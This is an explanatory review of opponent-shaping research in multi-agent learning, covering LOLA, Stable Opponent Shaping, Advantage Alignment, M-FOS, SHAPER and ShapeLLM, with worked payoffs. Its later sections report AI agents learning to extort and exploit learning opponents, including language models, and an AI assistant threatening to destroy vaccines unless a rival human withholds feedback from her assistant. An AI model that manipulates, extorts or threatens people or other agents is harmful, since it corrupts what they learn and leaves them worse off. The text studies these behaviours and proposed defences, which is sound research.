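The bottom row of the table supports the more hopeful view that equally able agents, if they can all shape one another, will settle into an arrangement that benefits everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA whatever the other does, and both do best when both have switched. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent. Against ordinary LOLA it earned −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, so the extra sophistication didn't help. They suggest that two LOLA agents may be a stable equilibrium among local, gradient-based learning rules, but they don't prove it, and they leave open whether an opponent using a wider search could exploit LOLA.

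There is good evidence that LOLA agents cooperate with each other. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81% for the LOLA pairs and 21% for the naive ones. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, the LOLA pairs' average fell to −1.17 and their probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66%.

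The duopoly turns out differently because a firm wants its rival to sell less and can bring this about only by selling more, which hurts the rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player wants its partner to cooperate and can bring this about by rewarding cooperation. The more the player's own cooperation depends on the partner's last move, the stronger the partner's incentive to cooperate. The partner's cooperation also benefits the player, so both factors in the shaping term are positive, and LOLA strengthens this dependence until a naive partner starts learning to cooperate.

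In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner earned less than the LOLA agent that steered it (−1.54 against −1.28), but more than the −1.99 it earned with another naive learner. This steering doesn't meet the conditions for hacking another agent's reward, because it didn't leave the naive learner worse off.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because the duopoly's firms choose a single quantity and can't respond to each other's past sales, while the players in the prisoner's dilemma remember one round. Firms with a memory could punish overproduction and might hold each other to 3 units and a profit of 18, as members of a cartel do. The example therefore shows that equal ability to steer does not guarantee cooperation, but not that equal agents generally fail to cooperate.

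Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report similar results for other games in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe and hunt a hare alone. LOLA agents tended to settle on the worse of these two equilibria, getting 1 each instead of 4 each. In another game, they got 2 and 1, when they could have got 3 and 2 if one player had led.

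In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and do worst if neither swerves. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found an outcome in this game close to the price war. M-FOS and SHAPER, two methods that learn to shape opponents over many updates, both went straight. The new method Lee and colleagues were testing didn't give way to them, so the players mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores in Chicken when each method played a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues suspect that training only against naive learners had taught these methods mainly to exploit opponents.

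Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, is an update rule that a training process discovered by playing many opponents. It never sees an opponent's policy or rewards. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. With a copy of itself, it reached mutual cooperation in 99.8% of the final rounds. But during training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy in such pairs with the average of the two players' payoffs. This directly rewarded the rule for helping its copies, so its cooperation with them is little evidence of what purely selfish equals would do.

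### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, traced LOLA's failures to what they call "arrogant" behaviour. Each agent pushes ahead and assumes the other will adjust. Their illustration is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions and apply forces x and y to the pedals. They lose (x + y)² if they work against each other, but each also likes pedalling forwards, so the losses are

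L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x

L² = (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1. If each rider contributes 0.5, both losses are zero. LOLA agents move away from this point even if they start there, because the shaping term isn't zero. With the cross term included and a step size of 0.1, two riders who start with equal forces end with forces that total 1.33, and each loses 0.44. Letcher and colleagues prove that in this game LOLA can only converge to outcomes that are worse for both, whatever the step size.

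They compare LOLA with LookAhead, a rule that Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010. A LookAhead agent also predicts the other agent's next update, but treats it as a fixed number that its own choice can't affect. LookAhead therefore keeps the cross term described above and drops the shaping term. Two LookAhead firms in the duopoly reach a stable output of 4 units each. However, LookAhead agents don't try to influence other agents, and they mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

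Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) mixes the two rules by multiplying the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, where p = 0 gives LookAhead and p = 1 gives LOLA with the cross term. At every learning step, SOS lowers p if the shaping term would turn the players' combined step against the direction LookAhead would take. It also shrinks p towards zero as the players' ordinary slopes approach zero, which happens near an equilibrium, so agents can shape each other strongly only while they are far from one.

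Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable resting point of the ordinary learning process if the players start close enough to it and take small enough steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, so the added caution didn't prevent cooperation. In the duopoly, the only such resting point is (4, 4), where each firm earns 16. SOS would keep the firms out of the price war, but it wouldn't lead them to the 18 each could earn if both sold 3. Qiao and colleagues found the same limit in Stag Hunt, where SOS agents, like LOLA agents, tended towards the worse equilibrium. The proof also assumes that every player follows SOS, so it guarantees nothing for a naive firm whose rival uses the method.

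### Advantage Alignment

To use LOLA, the steering agent has to know the other agent's parameters, reward and learning rule, and compute how one agent's gradients change with the other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tried replacing the true parameters with a model fitted to the opponent's observed moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player pick up red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. When LOLA agents could see each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. With fitted models, the figure was about 60%, not far above the 50% for players that take every coin they can reach.

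Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, found a way to shape an opponent without its parameters. Their method relies on the advantage of a move, which is the return a player can expect after the move minus its average expected return in that situation. Standard training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment leaves that procedure alone and changes the number it uses. At time t, agent 1 replaces its own advantage A¹ₜ with

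A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) × A²ₜ

The bracketed term is the sum of agent 1's past advantages, with older ones weighted less, and A²ₜ is the other agent's current advantage. Moves that benefit the other agent become more likely if the past has gone well for agent 1, and moves that harm it become more likely if the past has gone badly.

Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the other agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from the action. Agent 1 can't set these Q-values directly, but its later actions affect them. If an action by the other agent was good for agent 1, agent 1 makes that action look more valuable by treating the other agent well in the rounds that follow. This changes the other agent's value estimates, while its reward function stays the same, as in LOLA.

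The prisoner's dilemma shows how this produces reciprocity. Both players start by choosing at random, so each averages 2 per round. A player's advantage in a round is its payoff minus 2. In the second round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and +1.5 for its partner, averaged over the partner's move. With γ at 0.96 and β at 1, the modified advantage of cooperating depends on the first round as follows.

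| First round | Player's advantage then | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.88 |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | +2 | +2.26 |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | −2 | −3.26 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.88 |

The modified advantage of defecting is the same number with the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the player towards tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues found a policy close to tit-for-tat in their experiments with the game, where the agents could remember all earlier moves.

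The weight β determines how much a player steers the other agent's learning. At β = 0 it is an ordinary learner, for which cooperating always has an advantage of −0.5. After a round of mutual cooperation, β has to exceed about 0.36 before cooperating again becomes attractive. In the derivation, β describes how sharply the other agent's choices follow its estimates. In practice, the developers set it as a weight on shaping, so it is one possible measure of how strongly an agent steers. If β is too high for the actual opponent, the agent gives up reward for influence it doesn't get, as it does with an exaggerated h in the duopoly.

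Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where all the actions a player uses are equally good for it. Unlike LOLA agents, their agents therefore don't abandon an equilibrium. But always defecting is also an equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so Advantage Alignment won't help two players leave it once they have reached it.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also argues that LOLA performs Advantage Alignment implicitly. However, the paper's proof expands the cross term, which Foerster and colleagues had dropped, so it doesn't establish the link for LOLA's shaping term. Advantage Alignment is more directly connected to LOQA, the method it builds on, because the two formulas differ only by a scaling factor.

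The learning agent still has to observe or infer the other agent's rewards, because the method uses them to train a second critic, a network that predicts returns. In a bargaining game with several kinds of item, Duque and colleagues made each player's valuations public, because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners by using the opponent's value function. A firm can rarely observe its rival's profits so precisely. The derivation also assumes that the other agent learns to maximise its own return. The learning agent can't shape an opponent that never adapts, though it can still refuse to cooperate with it.

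### From the Coin Game to an investment simulation

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a Coin Game league that also included LOQA, M-FOS, POLA (a successor to LOLA), and players that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. They trained ten versions of each learning method and had them play 50 episodes of 16 steps against the versions of every other method. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the unconditional cooperators, and the defectors couldn't exploit them. Advantage Alignment did about as well as LOQA.

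The agents trained with Advantage Alignment showed restraint towards unconditional cooperators, although taking all of a cooperator's coins would have earned them a higher score. They had stopped learning by the time they met these opponents in the league, so the results show that this training produces a reciprocating player, but not how such a player would treat a naive learner that was still adapting to it.

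In a larger test, seven agents shared an orchard whose apples grow back only if some are left nearby. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent played alongside two exploiters and scored an average of 1.63 each. The best of the other methods scored 0.94 on the same scale. Duque and colleagues used the best of ten training runs, so the 1.63 figure doesn't show what a typical run achieves.

Independent support is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each existing method with its original settings before admitting it to their tournaments. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment or LOQA, so they excluded both. A mistake by either the original developers or Lee and colleagues could explain the failures, but most of the evidence for each method still comes from the group that developed it.

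The same group has since applied it to climate investment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses InvestESG, a simulation in which, by default, five companies and three investors make decisions over a hundred years. The companies choose how much to spend on limiting climate change, and the investors choose which companies to fund. Spending by one company lowers the risk of heatwaves, floods and droughts for all of them.

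With the original settings, the simulation posed little dilemma. Even investors that cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores hardly changed the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied the effect of climate spending on risk by 70. At that setting, spending was worthwhile for the companies as a group, but individual companies had too little incentive to pay for it. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared. They also spent significantly less on climate protection than ordinary learners given environmental incentives, which the researchers attribute to more strategic spending.

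The seventyfold change makes this a test of the algorithm in an altered simulation, so the results don't support investment advice. The many-player version also steers less precisely than the two-player version, because it adds up the other agents' current advantages and multiplies all of them by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. A company that has done well because four others protected the climate is therefore pushed to help all of its rivals, including the one that spent nothing.

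## Exploiting a learner over many rounds of learning

LOLA predicts only one step ahead, so it misses most of what a steering agent can gain from a slow learner. Suppose both firms in the duopoly start at 4 units and firm 2 learns in steps of 0.1. If firm 1 jumps to 6 units and stays there, its profit drops from 16 to 12. Firm 2 then cuts its quantity to 3.8, then 3.64, and continues towards 3, and firm 1's profit rises with each cut. After five updates, firm 1 earns more than 16 again, having given up about 10 in total. Its profit then climbs towards 18. Over 100 steps it averages 17.7, while a LOLA firm that predicts the next step correctly settles at 16.53.

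A firm can find this plan only if it adds up its profits over the whole course of its rival's learning.

### The meta-game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a training method based on this kind of long-run total. M-FOS treats the target's learning as a game, called the meta-game, in which each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The steering agent picks a policy, the two agents play an episode, and the target updates by its own learning rule. The steering agent then picks its next policy based on the result.

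Let πₜ be the steering agent's policy in episode t and θₜ the target's. M-FOS maximises

Vˢ(π₁, θ₁) + Vˢ(π₂, θ₂) + … + Vˢ(π₁₀₀, θ₁₀₀)

where each θₜ₊₁ depends on πₜ and θₜ through the target's learning rule. A policy that does badly in one episode can still raise the total if it moves the target somewhere profitable.

Unlike LOLA, M-FOS requires only observations of how the target's learning rule affects its behavior, not the rule itself, so Lu and colleagues call it model-free. After 100 episodes, a new target with a random policy replaces the old one, and training adjusts how M-FOS picks policies to increase the next total reward. Lu and colleagues trained it with either PPO or a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes many copies of a network and keeps the best.

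M-FOS still needs a lot of access to its target. In the prisoner's dilemma it observes the target's exact policy as a list of probabilities, though in the Coin Game it observes only what happened in the last episode. It also has to practise, and with PPO, Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel, each with a separate target. A firm with one rival cannot practise this way unless it can simulate that rival well, but someone who wants to exploit a widely sold pricing program could buy a copy and practise on it.

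### Extortion

To judge M-FOS's scores one needs to know how much a steering agent could take from a target that learns perfectly. The answer comes from William Press and Freeman Dyson, who in 2012 discovered a family of fixed strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. As Lu and colleagues explain, these strategies force a straight-line relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortion strategy chooses a line that favours its user. With the payoffs used here, where mutual defection gives 1 each, the line is

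Vˢ − 1 = k × (Vᵀ − 1)

With k = 3, whatever the target gains over mutual defection, the steering agent gains three times as much.

One such strategy is to cooperate with probability 0.6 after the target has cooperated, and never after it has defected. If the target cooperates in a share c of the rounds, the steering agent cooperates in a share 0.6c. In the long run the average payoffs are then

steering agent: 1 − 0.6c + 3c = 1 + 2.4c

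target: 1 − c + 3 × 0.6c = 1 + 0.8c

The first surplus is three times the second for every c. The target does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.8 and the steering agent 3.4.

The 0.6 is d from the first description of this game, the amount by which cooperating raises the chance that the partner cooperates next. For a strategy that never cooperates after a defection, k = (3 − d)/(3d − 1), so the steering agent extorts more when it rewards cooperation less.

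| d | k | Steering agent earns | Target earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| just above 1/3 | very large | almost 3.67 | just above 1 |

At d = 1/3, or about 0.35 with the discounting used earlier, the target no longer gains anything by cooperating.

Any target can average at least 1 by always defecting. Against a target that averages at least 1, the steering agent can average at most 3.67. It reaches this maximum when the target cooperates in every round and the steering agent defects in two rounds out of three. The steering agent then averages (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.67 and the target averages (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.

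Extortion usually doesn't meet the loss condition for hacking another agent's reward. Two naive learners would end up with 1 each, so a target that earns 1.8 from an extortionist is better off than it would have been with another naive learner. It does worse only in comparison with having a fair partner. To meet the loss condition, the steering agent has to push the learner's payoff below what the learner would have secured by defecting.

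### How M-FOS pushes a learner below that level

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A steering agent that defects in half the rounds against a constant cooperator averages −0.5 per round and leaves the target with −2, the same as mutual defection, so −0.5 is the most it can get by extortion in this game.

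| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS almost reaches the limit against the naive learner. Lu and colleagues found that it plays tit-for-tat until the target is cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the target's policy swings in response. Extortion alone would not explain the result, since an extorted target would get at least −2.

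In a small version of this cycle, the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the target has a single probability of cooperating, now 80%, and a learning rate of 0.1. Against tit-for-tat, each extra unit of cooperation lowers the target's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 3 through the opponent's response. The slope of its payoff is therefore 2, and one episode raises its cooperation by 20 percentage points. Against a constant defector the slope is −1, and one episode lowers its cooperation by 10 points, so one episode of tit-for-tat offsets two of constant defection.

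| Episode | Steering agent's policy | Target cooperates | Steering agent earns | Target earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 80% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | Always defect | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Always defect | 90% | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 3.43 | 0.9 |

After the third episode the target is back at 80% and the cycle starts again. Every update is correct for the policy the target has just faced, but two out of three come too late. The target earns less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. The loss grows with the size of its steps. With steps of 0.01, it earns 0.99 from the same cycle.

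A target that adapted instantly would not be exploited this way. Lu and colleagues tested a target that was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards its best response. M-FOS's score fell to −0.71, within the limit, and its policy was close to one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

Foerster and colleagues had left open whether an opponent with a wider search could exploit LOLA. The M-FOS result shows that one can, but the evidence is thinner than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues report the better of their two training methods for each opponent. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. Only the genetic algorithm found the exploiting policy. Against the naive learner, PPO produced the scores in the table, −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the target, while the genetic algorithm produced −0.745 and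 −1.69. Naive learners get −1.98 with each other, so M-FOS left its target worse off when trained with PPO and better off when trained with the genetic algorithm, even though its goal was the same.

M-FOS also lost once, to LOLA in Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken. In this game, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. M-FOS beat a naive learner by 0.97 to −1.03, but got −0.94 against LOLA, which got 0.87. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, and M-FOS started from a random policy, so LOLA had in effect committed first. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

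### SHAPER and learners it has never met

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to direct it. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced the pair with SHAPER, a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. SHAPER also keeps this memory from episode to episode and clears it only when a new target arrives. The memory holds the moves of the current episode, which they call history, and a record of earlier episodes, which they call context. The agent needs the history to retaliate, and the context shows how the target is learning.

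In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned −0.1 per round and its naive target earned −2.8. A player would get the same result by defecting in nine rounds out of ten against someone who always cooperates. SHAPER's payoff is well above the −0.5 limit of extortion. In the same tests, M-FOS earned −0.6 and its target −2.3. Khan and colleagues had stopped training SHAPER before the tests and paired it with 20 newly started naive learners, which kept learning. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to exploit a type of learner and then exploit learners of that type that it never encountered in training.

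Khan and colleagues also checked whether SHAPER uses its memory of earlier episodes. They let the target learn for two episodes and then froze it. After that, SHAPER could no longer influence what the target learned, so its best plan was to exploit the target's fixed policy. SHAPER switched to defection and averaged −0.8, while a version without memory between episodes didn't adapt and averaged −1.25.

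Their work casts doubt on the Coin Game as a test. They noticed that a fully trained agent can pick up every coin before a beginner gets there, which stops the beginner from learning anything. M-FOS got its most lopsided result in this game, 44.26 against −24.62. Some of that gap may come from M-FOS having had more practice, although Lu and colleagues found that the target learned to favour coins of its own colour, as one would expect if M-FOS was steering it.

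In a richer game, a prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, SHAPER was as selfish as in the simpler game but made its target better off. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet, and the tokens they hold determine how they act. SHAPER collected most of the defect tokens early on, so its target was left with cooperate tokens and learned to prefer them. SHAPER earned 22.44 per episode and the target 21.49, while pairs of naive learners earned 5.56 each.

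### ShapeLLM

Language models lack the kind of recurrent memory SHAPER uses, so Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, puts the same information in the prompt. The steering agent's prompt contains the rules, the last pair of moves, and a running count of outcomes since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The target updates after every episode, while the steering agent updates only at the end of the trial, to maximize its total reward over all five episodes.

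The models, the learning method and the target's short prompt are the same as for the naive pairs described earlier. Any answer other than the two permitted letters is an illegal move and receives a penalty. Garcia Segura and colleagues first released the work in October 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The table gives average payoffs per round over 100 games by each trained pair. The steering results come from five random seeds per game.

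| Game | Two naive learners | Steering agent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma result meets all the conditions for hacking another agent's reward. The target earned 0.10 instead of 1.00, while the steering agent earned 3.96 instead of 1.00. The steering agent could never have earned more than 1 from a target that had learned to defect. The target's reward, the payoffs of the game, never changed.

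In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player who chooses at random can't lose on average, so the target's score of −0.99 means it had become almost perfectly predictable. Heads-heads and tails-tails occurred about equally often, so the target wasn't stuck on one side of the coin. Garcia Segura and colleagues slowed the naive learners tenfold in this game because, at the usual speed, even two naive learners fell into fixed patterns. The slower learning probably also made it harder for the target to get out of a losing pattern.

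In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. Naive pairs always settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player came out ahead varied from run to run, so their average payoff was 2. The steering agent sharply reduced its swerving early in training and won nearly every time. The target responded by swerving, which was sensible because 1 is better than −5.

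In Stag Hunt, the target gained as much as the steering agent. Nine out of ten naive pairs ended up hunting hare and got 1 each, whereas every run with a steering agent ended with both hunting stag and getting about 4 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which they raised the steering agent's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 (last row of the table). With the same method, the target's payoff rose from 0.10 to 2.86.

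### Three phases of training

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both models cooperated often at first. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe three phases after that. The steering agent first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while at a level high enough to keep the target cooperating. Finally, it reduced its cooperation slowly until it hardly cooperated at all, while the target continued to cooperate.

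The final payoffs imply how often each player cooperated. If the steering agent cooperates with probability p and the target with probability q, they earn 1 − p + 3q and 1 − q + 3p per round, respectively. Their payoffs were 3.96 and 0.10, so the target must have cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the steering agent in about 3%. The target gave up 1 per round to get back at most 0.1 on average. It would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting.

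The loss is much larger than the cycle of friendly and hostile episodes can explain, and no experiment in the paper isolates its cause. It probably arose partly because the target learned only from moves it made. Each update drew on 100 rounds, so a target that defects less than 1% of the time tries defection less than once per update on average and rarely gets evidence that defection pays. The delivery robot that stopped using the river road had the same problem. The training method may also have contributed. PPO training of language models usually penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour, as it did here, and gemma's original behaviour was fairly cooperative. But naive pairs trained with the same penalty all ended in defection, so the penalty can't have been enough without a partner that rewarded cooperation for long enough to make it a habit.

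Targets that started out less cooperative did slightly better. Because gemma's first choices depend on which letters stand for the moves, the researchers chose letters that made it cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at the start. These targets ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively. The steering agent reduced its own cooperation faster against targets that started out more cooperative.

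### Was it the extra information?

The steering agent receives more information than its target, which alone might explain why it won. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this by also giving one player in a naive pair the outcome counts, but only for the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma both players still ended with 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near zero.

In Chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 and the other 1.38, but this lead came from gemma's habits with particular letters. At the start of training, the informed player already went straight while the other swerved in 40% of rounds. When the researchers changed the second player's letters so that the opposite outcome was common at the start, the informed player got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent facing an opponent with those same letters got 2.99.

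The test rules out one explanation for the exploitation, but slow updating remains a possible one. The informed player trained with the target's settings, updating after every episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ShapeLLM agent updated a fifth as often, with a tenth of the learning rate and a limit on each policy change that was 2,000 times tighter. An ordinary learner with those slow settings would have been a useful comparison, because a player that changes slowly is a bit like one that has committed to a strategy. According to an online summary of the version that Garcia Segura and colleagues published at ICLR, exploitation failed when they removed only the record of earlier episodes, which would mean that slow updating isn't enough on its own.

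### How far the language-model result reaches

When the researchers listed the moves in a different order, ShapeLLM's scores in the prisoner's dilemma were similar, at 3.99 for the steering agent and 0.02 for the target. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, but the target still scored below 1, with 0.53 to the steering agent's 3.50. With the reordered prompt, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and in some runs they never tried anything else until the researchers added a reward for exploring.

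This was one of many adjustments. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the target's settings nearly constant, to represent an opponent that the steering agent can't control, but tuned the steering agent's settings for each game and often for each opponent. With default settings, outcomes varied widely between seeds. A real-world attacker would need either luck or repeated attempts on the same kind of target.

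The evaluation also leaves some doubt about how long the exploitation would last. The paper describes no learning during the 100 test games, but doesn't explicitly say that learning was switched off. An appendix repeats the test with games of 50 and 100 rounds and reports nearly the same scores, 3.97 and 0.09 in the prisoner's dilemma. If both models were frozen, longer games couldn't have helped the target recover, because its prompt included only the last pair of moves and it couldn't notice a pattern. Training provides better evidence of steering, because the exploitation grew while the target was still updating. The experiment doesn't show whether the target would have started defecting if training had continued.

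Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER more strictly, by fixing the steering agent and giving it new learners to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained each steering agent and its target together from start to finish, and do not describe replacing the target between trials or testing the steering agent against a new one. Their result shows that a language model can learn to exploit the particular learner it trains with, but leaves open whether it could exploit another.

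The small size of the model limits this result, as it did the result for naive pairs. The online summary mentions another test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is even smaller. A larger model might recognize that a partner that defects 97% of the time is exploiting it, since it would only have to read the payoffs, but it might also be better at steering. Conversation could help either side, by letting a steering agent make false promises or letting a target ask why its partner keeps defecting.

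### Larger models and targets that adapt without training

Work with larger language models has so far addressed related questions. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a range of open models in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma that they disguised by calling the moves A and B. Ordinary reinforcement learning made all the models greedy, which supports the view that naive learners drift towards defection. The resulting agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI running with little reasoning effort, because it was too cooperative. But GPT-OSS-120B wasn't learning, so the agents exploited it without steering it. In another test, Piche and colleagues fixed an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and let a naive learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit the fixed agent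 and moved towards cooperation.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models of several sizes to account for their influence on a counterpart, and reports better strategic reasoning in cooperative and competitive games. Such training might well make models better at steering other agents. But the paper's experiments use self-play and don't measure how much a trained model can take from a learner.

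A deployed language model can adapt within a conversation even though its parameters are usually fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tested whether that kind of adaptation is enough to make an agent exploitable. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents, until it could work out during an episode whom it was facing and adjust its play. Then they froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to use the first one's adjustments to force it into unfair cooperation. The same tendency to adapt that made the first agent good at dealing with unfamiliar opponents also made it exploitable, so an agent that still adapts to its partner can be a target even after its training has ended.

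When two of these extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An extortionist profits only if its partner cooperates, and here both agents adapted and applied the same pressure. The frozen agent could also adapt, but it had never trained against an opponent that exploited its adaptation.

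## Changing what another agent learns to want

ShapeLLM's target earned almost nothing, but it pursued the same payoffs throughout. By contrast, when an assistant learns its goal from a person, a rival who influences that person can leave the assistant faithfully pursuing the wrong goal.

### The vaccine game

Ward and his co-authors illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant, who make two types of vaccine during a pandemic. The members of a team share the reward

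R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type. Here θ is a preference between 0 and 1, not a policy's parameters, and the two teams may have different values. Each person knows her own θ, but her assistant has to infer it.

The people first say which type they prefer. The assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One team's assistant can also make a binding threat to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds truthful feedback. Her best reply is to give in. In the diagrams of *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback*, a set of slides on the same problem, the assistant learns about θ only through the person's action, so it has no other way to learn about θ if she withholds feedback.

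As a numerical example of the threat, suppose N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of each type that the two assistants make. Suppose also that θ is 0.8 for the threatening team and 0.2 for its rival, and that an assistant that hears nothing assumes θ is 0.5. That assistant makes 50 of each type, which it expects to be worth 50, rather than 90 of one type, which it expects to be worth only 45.

| | Threatening team's assistant makes | Rival assistant makes | Threatening team gets | Rival team gets |
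|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90 of type one | 90 of type two | 90 | 90 |
| Threat | 90 of type one | 50 of each | 122 | 68 |

The rival's human gives in because getting 68 is better than getting nothing. The threatener gains 32 and the rival team loses 22. The whole gain comes from what the rival assistant failed to learn. This meets the conditions for hacking another agent's reward.

### The shared value prior

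Ward and his co-authors propose to remove the incentive to manipulate with a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that all people want similar things. In the vaccine game, the assistants assume that the two teams' values of θ differ by less than some small ε. Ward and his co-authors report that manipulation is no longer beneficial if ε is at most 1/18.

That number comes from the choice between 90 vaccines of one type and 50 of each. Ninety of type one are worth 90θ, while 50 of each are worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50, whatever θ is. So 90 of type one is better only if θ exceeds 5/9, which is 1/18 above one half. Similarly, 90 of type two is better only if θ is below 4/9.

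Suppose an assistant's own human says she prefers type one. Her θ is then above one half, and it averages 0.75 if all such values are equally likely. The assistant expects 67.5 from making 90 of type one, so it would make those. But if the other team's human then says she prefers type two, that human's θ is below one half. With the prior, the assistant can conclude that its own human's θ is less than 1/18 above one half, and therefore below 5/9, so it should make 50 of each. The assistant learned this about its own goal from the other team's human, and couldn't have learned it from her if it had silenced her.

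Ward and his co-authors explain the result by arguing that an agent manipulates another's action only if influencing it is worth more than observing it, and that the prior makes observing worth more. But in this game, the information gained by observing has little value. If preferences are spread evenly, two people who satisfy the prior name different types in only about one game in 36, and in those games switching to 50 of each gains at most 5.

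The prior probably works mainly by making an assistant expect the other human to want what its own human wants. In that case, the other human's assistant would make 90 vaccines of the type both humans prefer. Silencing her would reduce this to 50 of each type, so carrying out the threat would hurt the team that made it.

### What if people want different things?

Both effects depend on people really having similar preferences. Ward and his co-authors call this realistic in open-ended settings and cite work in psychology. They also argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, since it lets their assistants learn more about their own rewards.

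But the selfish reason disappears if the assumption is false. When the teams have θ at 0.8 and 0.2, as before, an assistant with the prior hears the two people disagree, wrongly concludes that its own human is nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each type. If the rival assistant doesn't have the prior, it makes 90 of type two. The team that adopted the prior then gets 68, instead of the 90 it would have got without the prior.

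Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Ward's online summary. He argued that an assistant eventually learns all it can about its reward, after which it has no reason to observe the other human and can start manipulating her. He was already wary of building in an assumption that might be false, and thought doing so was particularly bad if the benefits were only temporary.

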